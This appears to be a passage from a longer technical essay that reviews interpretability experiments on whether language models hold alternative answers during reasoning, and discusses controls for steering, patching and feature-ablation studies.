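Researchers can measure the strength of each answer at many points in a written chain of thought. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a way to do this without access to the model's internal activity. The researchers go back to one token in a response the model has written, replace it with other likely tokens, and let the model continue from each. They then measure how often the continuations end in each answer, weighting each continuation by the probability of its replacement token, to estimate how undecided the model was at that point. In GPT-3.5, confidence in an answer sometimes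 rose from low to high after a single token.

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combined this method with steering in Llama-3.2 3B. In the paper's main example, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model must work out the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit, but the model wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and ended with a 3% loss. At the word "loss", the estimated probabilities shifted sharply from the profit answer to the loss answer.

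The researchers steered the model towards the profit answer using the average difference between its activity in 500 responses that ended in that answer and 500 that didn't. They added this difference to the model's activity at one token of the original response and at every token generated afterwards, then sampled ten continuations. Steering success was the share that ended in a 3% profit, minus the share that would have done so without steering. It was fairly high when steering began before the word "loss" and almost zero when it began after.

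Across the tokens of this response, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability of the profit answer without steering, with both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation averaged 0.64 over four questions. These results show that it is easier to steer a model towards an answer it already has some chance of giving. This differs slightly from Zur and colleagues' conclusion that models are easiest to steer when they are least certain.

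Some of this correlation would appear even if steering had the same effect at every token. Suppose steering always adds 2 to the log-odds of the profit answer. If that answer starts at 20%, it rises to about 65%, a gain of 45 percentage points, but if it starts at 1%, it rises to only about 7%, a gain of 6 points. The correlation therefore doesn't show that an undecided model responds differently to steering. Measuring the change in log-odds at each token would show whether it does.

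Once the word "loss" is in the text, it also makes steering harder, because every later token can attend to it and steering has to work against what the model has already written. The steering direction also came from a late point in the responses, where the final answer had probably already appeared, so it may partly represent having written "3% profit" rather than leaning towards that answer.

Zur and colleagues also tested whether the activity at a token contains information about all the possible outcomes. They trained a probe to predict the estimated probabilities of the answers from Llama's activity at each token of ten problems. As a control, they trained another probe on Gemma-2 2B's activity as it read the same text. On tokens left out of training, the prediction error (KL divergence) at layer 8 was 0.11 for Llama's activity and 0.19 for Gemma's. Always predicting the most common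 answer gave an error of 0.85.

So most of the information was in the text, but Llama's activity seems to have contained some further information about what Llama would do. The comparison isn't exact, because the models differ in size and design. The held-out tokens also seem to come from the same responses as the training tokens, so a probe could do well partly because neighbouring tokens have similar outcomes.

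This loosely supports the representation claim. The activity contains information about how likely each answer is, though perhaps only as properties of the reasoning so far, from which the probe computes the odds. The steering result doesn't support the fallback claim, because the researchers added the profit answer's direction instead of removing the loss answer's. Resampling shows that the model could have given the profit answer, since a different word would often have led to it, but it doesn't show whether the model compared the two answers while writing.

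### One sentence in favour of the runner-up

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect by changing the text in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b had to move through a small grid drawn in text characters, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it wrote out its reasoning and then chose left, right, up or down.

There were only four possible actions, so the researchers could track all of them. They stopped the reasoning at many points, made the model choose immediately, and recorded the probability of each action. The action the model eventually chose had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable action changed six times on average before settling, and in half of the decisions it had settled by about the middle of the reasoning.

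In one experiment, the researchers added a sentence stating that the current runner-up was the correct move. They analysed 201 cases in which the runner-up differed from the model's final choice in the unaltered run. The table groups these cases by how probable that final choice was when the researchers added the sentence, and also shows the results of changing the model's internal activity instead.

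| Change | Switched to the intended action |
|---|---|
| Sentence for the runner-up, eventual action below 70% | 100% |
| Same sentence, eventual action at 70–85% | 92.5% |
| Same sentence, eventual action at 85–95% | 90.0% |
| Same sentence, eventual action at 95% or more | 62.5% |
| Steering towards another action | 3.6% |
| Steering in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replacing the activity of the last 12 tokens | 20.8% |

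A neutral sentence that named no action changed the model's choice in 9.6% of cases, so little of the effect comes from simply adding text. But adding the sentence for the runner-up changes the model's input rather than intervening on a concept inside the model. Its success shows that the model takes account of what its reasoning states.

The relation between confidence and switching is similar to the one in the study by Zur and colleagues, and the same arithmetic applies. If the sentence adds a fixed amount to the runner-up's log-odds, it will overturn a narrow lead more often than a wide one. Suppose it adds 4, and only two actions have any real chance of being chosen. That is enough to overturn a favourite at 95%, which leads by about 2.9, but not one at 99%, which leads by about 4.6. The model doesn't need to compare reasons for the two actions to produce this pattern.

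The sentence also gives no reason. It begins "Wait, I should double-check this" and then names the correct move. A better test of weighing would add a fact about the grid, such as a wall in the favourite's path, and leave the model to draw the conclusion. The two unmentioned actions could serve as a baseline. If a fact that supports only the runner-up also lowers the favourite's odds relative to those two actions, something other than the runner-up's gain has weakened the favourite.

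Okcu and colleagues checked whether the model's preferred action changed because its beliefs about the grid had changed. At many points in the reasoning, they asked it whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The leading action changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). The model therefore rarely changed its preferred action because it had corrected one of these facts. It may still have been comparing routes, which the six questions don't cover.

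The weak results for internal changes may partly reflect how the researchers intervened. They chose where to intervene because the activity there predicted how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, which is different from predicting which action it favoured. They also changed activity at only the last 12 tokens before the forced choice. The median length of the reasoning was 1,480 tokens, so the model could still attend to a lot of earlier text that supported its original choice. An added sentence is also short, but it enters at the first layer and can affect the whole computation.

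*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports no such advantage for text. The researchers changed how certain a model's proposed answer sounded, then measured whether the model went back on that answer or stopped reasoning. Rewording had a modest effect, similar to or slightly weaker than steering along a confidence direction at a dose of 0.5. The reworded sentences kept the same answer, whereas Okcu and colleagues named a different one, so the content of a sentence may matter more than how confident it sounds.

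### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some experimental models carry out their intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of text. After reading the question, they produce a short series of these vectors, typically six, and feed each one back in as the input for the next step. Coconut and CODI are two methods for training such models. CODI trains a model that answers after hidden steps to match the internal state of one that has written its steps out. Because there is no text between the question and the answer, researchers can't mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the hidden reasoning.

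Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small three-layer CODI model on a task whose intermediate results they knew. The model multiplies two numbers and adds 1, then multiplies the result by a third number and adds 1 again, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 at each step. With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is the remainder, 16.

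Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result at all six hidden steps. They then replaced the activity at one position with activity from another problem that had the same last number but a different intermediate result. This changed the answer mainly when they made the replacement at the marker that starts the hidden reasoning or at one of the first two steps, and the effect quickly disappeared at later steps.

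They also damaged the second input number and restored the original activity at one position at a time. Restoring it at the start marker, after the second layer, brought accuracy back to 100%. Recovery was about 80% at the first hidden step and about 70% at the second in the earlier layers. At the later steps recovery was zero, although the intermediate result was readable there in a normal run.

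In another test, Liang and Pan prevented the answer position from attending to any of the hidden steps or the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. When they reopened the connection to just one of the first four steps, most of the accuracy returned. So the model can get the intermediate result from the third or fourth step, even though changing either one alone has little effect. The most likely reason is that the model has copies of the result at several positions, so when one copy is changed, the answer can still come from the others.

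As in the Texas experiment, the swaps show that the model uses an intermediate result it represents. They don't show that it considered another result, because each problem has only one correct value and the researchers supplied the other. The extra copies are backups for the same value, not a second candidate. These findings hold only for short problems. When the task required four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable.

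In larger models, the hidden vectors can matter much less. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied models of up to 8 billion parameters that reason in the style of Coconut. Removing all the hidden vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Replacing the whole series with one from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, while replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95%.

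Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe the replaced vectors as transferring a plan, because the model shifted towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If the 48.3% counts shifts of any size, it is about what chance would produce. They had more success when they made small changes to an early vector to make a particular answer more likely. These changes altered up to 24.1% of answers. The vectors can therefore influence the answer, but most answers don't seem to depend on them.

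### Whether Yes and No both persist

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, directly examined whether competing answers persist inside these models until one prevails. They randomly sampled several responses to each yes-or-no question and kept only the questions that the model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no, so that both answers were real possibilities.

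At each hidden step, they estimated the probability of each answer and took the smaller of the two as a measure of how far both were still in play:

S = min(p(yes), p(no))

If the model is split evenly, S is 0.5. If one answer has a probability of 95%, S is 0.05.

The result depended on how Li and colleagues read the probabilities. When they scored the two answers in a fixed answer template, S was low from the first step, as if the model had already chosen. When they placed the hidden vector in a separate prompt and read the next word, S stayed much higher and did not clearly fall until the last step. It was also higher in CODI models than in Coconut models. They suggest that the output can lean towards one answer early while the internal state still has information about the other.

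The high values could also mean that the vector contains no usable information about the answer, or that the separate prompt fails to bring it out. In either case, the reading would be roughly even between yes and no, so S would be close to 0.5. S therefore can't distinguish a model that represents both answers from one that represents neither. Questions that the model always answers the same way would be a useful control, because S should be much lower for them at the same steps if the reading works.

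Even with that control, the measure could support only the representation claim, because the probabilities of yes and no add up to one, so any rise in yes lowers no. Testing whether the model weighs the two answers would need a separate measure of support for each.

In another part of the study, Li and colleagues set one hidden vector at a time to zero. This changed around 10% to 20% of answers or more on maths problems in several models, and mostly less than 10% on common-sense questions. The most sensitive step was often in the middle of the series. Removing a vector in this way could in principle reveal a fallback answer, but they counted any change of answer without checking whether the new one had been the runner-up. On the yes-or-no questions, they could test for competition before the model has written anything by removing only the part of a vector that supports the leading answer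 and measuring whether support for the other answer rises at the next step.

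## Other explanations for a changed answer, and the controls that test them

An intervention can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use the targeted concept to reach that answer. It can also leave the answer unchanged even if the model does use the concept. Both misleading results have several known causes, and researchers can test for most of them.

### Doses beyond the normal range

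The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku used very different intervention strengths. Lindsey and colleagues set the preeclampsia features to −2× and the features for planned rhymes to −10×. In another experiment, they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, inhibited the features for opposites, and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language when the added features were set to about four times their activity in that English prompt, and the published results use six times.

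JumpReLU never outputs a negative number, so no text could give a transcoder feature an activation of −2× or −10×. The total activity along the feature's direction may still be normal, because other features also write to the residual stream. Researchers have to measure it to know.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural and altered activity for three common methods: adding the average difference in activity between two groups of prompts, replacing activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and patching a direction found by training. All three moved the activity away from its natural distribution.

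Values that are each normal can be abnormal in combination. Suppose a model's natural activity on some task fills a circle of radius 1. If researchers take the horizontal coordinate from a point at (1, 0) and the vertical coordinate from a point at (0, 1), they get (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

A difference between altered and normal activity is harmless if later layers ignore it. It is a problem if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in normal runs. In their example, a tiny network assigns each input a score, and a positive score means class A. Two natural examples of class A score 0.25 and 0.5, and two of class B score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B examples raises their scores to 0.5 and 0.25, so both now count as A. But the score of 0.5 comes entirely from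 a unit that is inactive for all four natural examples. A researcher who looked only at the scores would think the experiment had shown how the network normally arrives at A.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the altered activity to the nearest mixture of natural A examples. In the tiny network, both scores then fall to 0, which Grant and colleagues take as evidence that the original effect came from unnatural activity. The check seems too strict here, because the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two A examples, and the network doesn't classify that midpoint as A. The second B example also fails the check, although its new score came from a unit that natural A examples use.

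They also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activity from normal and repeating the intervention in different contexts, since a change with no visible effect in one context may alter the answer in another. When they trained a direction with an added penalty for unnatural activity, the activity stayed closer to normal and the intervention worked as well as before. They warn that the penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

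*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, automates a check of this kind. It measures how far the patched activity a lies from the natural average μ, taking account of how the activity normally varies (Σ):

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The library flags the activity if D is above 2, and labels the divergence "pernicious" if the patch also has at least a tenth of the effect under study. Both thresholds are doubtful for large models. For normally distributed activity, D is typically about the square root of the number of dimensions, so with 1,000 dimensions even an unaltered run would score about 32. The second threshold can't distinguish a hidden pathway from a real mechanism, because a successful intervention on a real mechanism also has a large effect.

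A graded dose is a simpler control, provided the researchers know which doses are natural. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, set the scale with pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers. If a component's activation is a(x) on one prompt and a(x′) on its partner, the activation at dose λ is

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is a(x′) − a(x). At λ = 1 the component has its normal value, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it has its partner's value. Doses between 1 and −1 stay within the range that the two prompts produce.

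On this scale, removing a component isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose the activation is 6 on one prompt and 2 on its partner. The neutral point is then 4, and setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes it well past its value when the opposite answer is right. For the preeclampsia case, the partner prompt could describe a similar patient with gallbladder disease. The researchers could then lower the preeclampsia features to their level for that patient, instead of to −2×.

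The new answers are often too specific to come from an overly strong intervention damaging the model, as with "Constantinople" or the Chinese synonym of "small". This is the best reply to concerns about the intervention's strength. "Decreased appetite" is much less specific, so the control is more important for the preeclampsia result.

### Features with the wrong label

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show how this check can mislead. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about its identity and sampled 12 answers to each question at every steering strength.

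Without steering, 87.5% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Adding more of the feature lowered the rate to 34.4% at a dose of +500, about a third of the normal length of the activity, and to 0% at +1000. If the label were right, the rate should have stayed high. At +500 the model wrote about being deep in contemplation, but most of these answers were very repetitive, so the model may have been partly breaking down.

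A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Subtracting it lowered the rate of disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from its label. But the share of responses in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, while the wording stayed almost as varied. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, but 61.1% of responses contained both, so it may be more accurate to say that the direction has two functions. They screened 50 features in Qwen3-1.7B and found no other clear switch, partly because the text had already degenerated at the doses that changed its style.

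A feature with a second function could easily produce a false runner-up. If subtracting the preeclampsia features directly promoted words about appetite, "decreased appetite" would appear even if the model had never represented gallbladder disease. Suppressing the biliary features as well would test this, but that is one of the controls missing from the experiment.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also test unusually thoroughly whether the size of a change explains its effect. When they suppressed one of three features in Qwen3-1.7B (philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder), recipes and repair instructions remained intact. When they suppressed all three together, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes.

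| Change to the activity | Outputs filled with codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| 50 random directions, matched in size | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five sets of three unrelated features, matched in size | 0 of 360 |

The size of the change therefore doesn't explain the codes. But the unrelated features did cause more ordinary failures, such as endless repetition, in 8.3% to 54.2% of their outputs, compared with 4.2% for the original three features. A control should therefore record which answer appears, not just whether the answer changes. Random directions are probably an easier control to pass than unrelated features, since later layers may respond less to them than to directions the model uses. In the pilot test, 31 of 40 recipes written under random steering were still intact and mentioned tomato or olive oil.

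The usual automatic checks for damage can also miss it. They detected no breakdown in some conditions where the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. They would have even less text to analyze in an answer of only a few words, as in the preeclampsia case.

A feature can also respond to something simpler than its label suggests. Researchers have often identified "reasoning features" by selecting those that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to its typical wording. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text that contained no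 reasoning. This noticeably activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected and wrote counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and others were paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. After up to ten rounds per feature, it had classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many of them responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

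A feature that tracked reasoning well but not perfectly could fail this test, because the search for exceptions continued until it found several or ran out of rounds. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may spread reasoning over many features, which their test of single features can't detect.

Their small steering test is hard to interpret. Amplifying three candidate features one at a time in Gemma-3-12B never improved its scores on two difficult benchmarks. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but one feature lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the steering probably disrupted the model's answers in general.

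Unlike these candidates, the preeclampsia features can't simply be responding to their own name, because the prompt never contains the word "preeclampsia". They could still be responding to the style of a case report about a pregnant woman with a high blood pressure reading. To test this, researchers could describe the same patient in everyday language or write a report in the same style about a healthy pregnancy.

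Even a correct label can be incomplete. For example, the direction for "ant" might also contain some of "6". The Jacobian lens researchers examined this possibility by comparing the layers in which the two swaps took effect.

### A route the model does not normally use

When researchers patch a single direction, the patch can work through a combination of activity that never affects the model's normal answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. It needs two directions at right angles to each other. The disconnected direction differs between the two prompts, but no later computation reads it. The dormant direction could change the answer, but it has the same value in both prompts. Neither would change the answer if patched alone, but their combination can:

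v = (disconnected + dormant) / √2

In an invented example, the disconnected direction has a value of 6 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, and the dormant direction has a value of 0 on both. The combined direction, v, then has a value of 6/√2, or about 4.2, on A and 0 on B. Patching v from A into B adds about 4.2 units along v, or 3 units along each of the two original directions. The dormant direction now has a value of 3, which it doesn't have on either prompt, and the answer changes.

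Such pairs are easy to find inside MLP layers, because many patterns of activity in a layer's hidden units have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found one in the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store", in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. They trained a direction in that layer to change the answer, and it appeared to encode the positions of the names. They found the same effect in factual recall, which may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer doesn't store. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role, and argue that patching there is less prone to the illusion.

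Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and they attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

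The disagreement is partly about what it means for a model to use a direction. Makelov and colleagues point out that their examples can also be described as a layer containing two parts that both carry the information and normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. They find this implausible in general, because it would have to be true of almost every MLP layer between two communicating components of a model.

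Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a measurement that doesn't require settling this. They compare patching a direction with patching the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that, approximately,

effect of the whole state = effect of the direction + effect of everything at right angles to it

If the effects of patching a direction and patching the rest of the state approximately add, the direction can have more effect than the whole state only when the rest shifts the answer the opposite way. In one test on film reviews, patching a learned direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the log-odds three times as much as patching the whole state. Under this approximation, the rest would have cancelled about two-thirds of the direction's effect.

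A direction is usually trained to make the desired answer as likely as possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only this goal, training the direction to match the effect of the whole input instead. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess effect just before the output. They conclude that the excess comes mostly from the training goal, so a larger effect from a trained direction isn't stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept.

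This problem affects the main experiments on Claude models less, because neither a transcoder nor the Jacobian lens involves training a direction to produce one particular answer. But Ameisen and colleagues still selected partly by effect, since for each group of features they chose the range of layers in which suppression affected the answer most. They also describe their choice of doses as "somewhat ad-hoc". Choosing the layers and doses on some prompts and testing them on others would avoid this.

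### Compensation in later layers

An unchanged answer can be misleading too, because later layers may make up for what an intervention removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might make it better at working with parts missing.

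*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied individual attention heads on the full range of training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied a lot. Some of it came from a small number of "erasure" neurons, which cancel part of the output of earlier components.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this is not a reaction to damage. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They changed these core neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right verdict. A backup that switches on after a loss should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 contributions fitted a straight line:

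E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is a fixed coefficient. For 52 of the directions, γ was negative, so they work against the core neurons in ordinary runs. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so the rule holds only for natural doses.

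Suppose a core neuron adds 3 to the log-odds of an answer and a counterweight subtracts 2. Setting the core neuron to its neutral value removes the 3, but the counterweight also falls to zero, so the log-odds drop by only 1. That drop correctly measures the neuron's total effect, but a researcher who mistook it for the direct contribution would underestimate that contribution by a factor of three.

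In a test of whether a model weighs two candidates, a runner-up that gains steadily as the favourite weakens is probably not a backup that formed in response to the loss. But a counterweight would also produce a steady gain, and it needn't represent a rival answer. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and measured their effect on the verdict. To show competition between diagnoses, researchers would have to find a negative coefficient connecting the features of one diagnosis to those of the other.

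After a null result, researchers should check whether the intervention changed anything in later layers, then suppress the suspected backup along with the original component. If the answer changes only when both are suppressed, the null result occurred because the backup compensated for the original component.

### What constrained patching guarantees

Constrained patching holds the MLP outputs fixed within a range of layers, so some effects inside the model result from the experiment's design. Adding a feature's direction again at every layer would be simpler, but it could count the same influence more than once, because the feature's effect in one layer may already include its effect in the previous layer.

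Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a chain in which feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a word more likely. Suppose the researchers inhibit A over layers 1 to 5, and B reads the residual stream at layer 3. With attention patterns fixed, the change in B's input equals the change in A multiplied by the connection strength in the attribution graph. B must therefore change as the graph predicts, even if the original model works differently.

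If C is at layer 5, it doesn't respond to the change in B, because the MLP outputs in between are fixed. If C is at layer 8, the model computes C's response normally. The prediction could then fail if mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the direct effect of A, or if the step from B to C doesn't exist in the original model.

The intervention may therefore have partly guaranteed the drop in the preeclampsia symptom features, depending on which layers they read from, but it could not have guaranteed the change in the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues trust changes in output most, both for this reason and because outputs are easier to interpret than features. However, an excessive dose or a mislabelled feature can also change the output, so measuring the output does not rule out those explanations.

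Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared each feature's predicted influence on later features with the observed effect. The rank correlation was 0.72, which suggests that inactive parts of the model don't usually cancel the effects of an ablation. Some of this agreement could be automatic, since they used constrained patching here as well.

In another test, the researchers made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

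An alternative, iterative patching, lets knock-on effects develop within the patched range. It is less suitable for testing one arrow because the disturbance is less precise, but it might be better for finding out whether preeclampsia suppresses gallbladder disease through other features.

### Choosing controls

The best control depends on which alternative explanation is most plausible. A random direction tests for general damage, but this control can be weak when there are only two possible answers, as in the yes-or-no steering experiments.

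When a control moves the intervention to another position, the feature may be inactive there. Multiplying its activation by −10 would then have no effect, so a null result would be meaningless. The researchers should instead add or subtract the same fixed amount at every position.

Reversing a swap can test whether the new answer is a default. In the Texas experiment, the model might say "Sacramento" by default, not because California replaced Texas. Replacing California with Texas in the prompt about Oakland should produce "Austin", which a default of "Sacramento" would not explain.

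| Control | Alternative explanation it tests | Result that counts against that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of the same size | Any large disturbance produces the new answer | The new answer rarely appears |
| Unrelated concept of equal size | Disturbing any concept the model uses produces it | Other concepts lead to different answers or to no change |
| Wrong position | The concept makes a word more likely wherever it is added | The same change has little effect elsewhere |
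| Graded dose, including zero | The effect occurs only in unnatural states | The answer changes at a dose within the natural range |
| Reverse swap | The model drifts towards a default answer | Each inserted concept produces its own answer |

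## From single cases to general claims

Experiments that change a model's hidden concepts cover anything from a single patient to thousands of sentences, so some support general claims much better than others. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found concepts using one kind of prompt and tested them on another. They used Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder for each layer. For each prompt, they took the most active features and linked those in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together. They then dropped features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text.

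Many of the remaining linked groups represented one concept, such as China, or one relation, such as "capital city". The prompts used to find them contained worked examples ("The capital city of Peru is Lima"), but the test prompts were plain questions. Removing the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group made the model answer "English" when asked about China's language.

The table compares this experiment with the main cases.

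| Experiment | Model | Prompts | Who supplied the alternative | Operation | Success | Main controls | Effect on the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues: preeclampsia | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | The model | Removal | Answer changed | Feature labels fixed in advance | New diagnosis |
| Lindsey and colleagues: "rabbit" suppressed | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | The model | Removal | "Habit" rose from 19% to 95% | Runner-up suppressed too | None written |
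| Lindsey and colleagues: rhyme injected | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25 | Researchers | Addition | 70% | Other token positions, in one poem | None written |
| Lindsey and colleagues: Texas replaced | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1, with 5 new places | Researchers | Replacement | 5 of 5 | Each feature group inhibited separately | None written |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*: two-step questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | Researchers, at random | Replacement | 70% | Other lenses, direct swaps of the answer | None written |
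| Same paper: one swap for many questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 192 trials | Researchers | Replacement | 40% | Double strength (53%) | None written |
| Deng and colleagues: countries, translation, verbs | Gemma 2 2B | 3 tasks | Researchers | Replacement | 96%, 75%, 48% | New question wording | None written |
| Hanna and Mueller: ambiguous sentences | Pythia-70m | 48, then 15,900 | Researchers | Replacement | Preference reversed | Random features | None written |
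| Cox and colleagues: yes-or-no answers | Five models, 1.5 to 9 billion parameters | 4 tasks | Researchers | Steering | Beat the control in all 20 combinations | Random directions | False premises, or conclusions that did not follow |

The model supplied the alternative in only two of these experiments, and each used a single prompt. In every experiment with a success rate over many prompts, the researchers supplied the alternative. The 70% success rate on two-step questions, for example, doesn't measure how often a model has a second diagnosis ready.

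Deng and colleagues also removed some concepts without inserting others, and the results show why the rate of fallbacks would be hard to measure. When they removed the China group for a question about China's capital, the top answer was "Madrid" at 39%, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". When they removed Nigeria, no answer rose above 8%, and the leading ones included "Islamabad" and "Kathmandu". These look like default answers, like "Albany" in the Dallas case. A count of fallbacks would have to exclude them, for example by recording the runner-up before each intervention.

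### How researchers chose the cases

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. They call the examples existence proofs, meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in some context, and say the limits of their tools bias the sample. They also say that even in the successful cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

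The quarter is a success rate for reading graphs, not the share of prompts on which Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead or considers alternatives. The other three quarters could contain many such cases or none. Selecting readable graphs could also bias the sample in either direction. A graph is presumably easiest to read when a few strong features lead to the answer. If a model weighed several diagnoses through many weak connections, its graph would probably be hard to read, and researchers would be less likely to publish it.

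A random sample, even a tiny one, supports some claim about a rate. Suppose someone draws one prompt at random, intervenes once and succeeds. If the true success rate were below 5%, this would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. We can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at least 5%, which rules out very little. For n successes in n random trials, the lower limit is

r = 0.05^(1/n)

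This gives 55% for five successes, 74% for ten and 95% for 59.

When some trials fail, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Swaps succeeded on 35 of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5, which gives a range of about 56% to 81%. They succeeded on 27 of 50 in Haiku 4.5, which gives about 40% to 67%. If the two sets of results are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the results are weak evidence that swaps work better in the larger model.

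A success that someone picks for display doesn't show how often an intervention works. Suppose an intervention works on only 5% of prompts. A researcher who tries 60 prompts still has a 95% chance of finding at least one success to publish, and a reader who sees only that success can't distinguish this intervention from one that nearly always works. The five correct capitals in the Dallas experiment would support a success rate of at least 55% if Lindsey and colleagues had drawn the places at random, but they chose the places themselves and used a higher dose for three.

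The selection of cases is less of a problem because of the order in which the researchers worked. They tried to run validation experiments only after identifying a case as interesting. If they kept to this, they chose the preeclampsia case for its graph and not because the intervention had worked, so the intervention was a test that could have failed. Calculating a success rate from such tests would require a count of every case that reached this stage, including any that failed.

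Trials can also be too similar. The 192 swaps succeeded 40% of the time, and the Wilson formula gives a range of 33% to 47%. But the formula assumes independent trials, and these came from only four categories, whose success rates differed widely. The success rate for a fifth category, such as diseases, could easily fall outside that range.

### Wordings and topics

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. He argues that interpretability research mostly looks for general laws but can only study particular model instances, each with its own architecture, initial parameters and training data. He adds in a footnote that the definition of an instance could also include the prompt. On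 that view, the preeclampsia experiment has a sample size of one for both model and prompt.

Translating a question changes its wording a great deal but keeps its meaning. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features involved were active in all three languages, which suggests that much of the mechanism is shared. Only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active on every version of a prompt but influential enough to survive pruning on only some of them, so it is risky to generalize from one graph. A second diagnosis might likewise appear in the graph for one description of a patient and be missing from the graph for a paraphrase.

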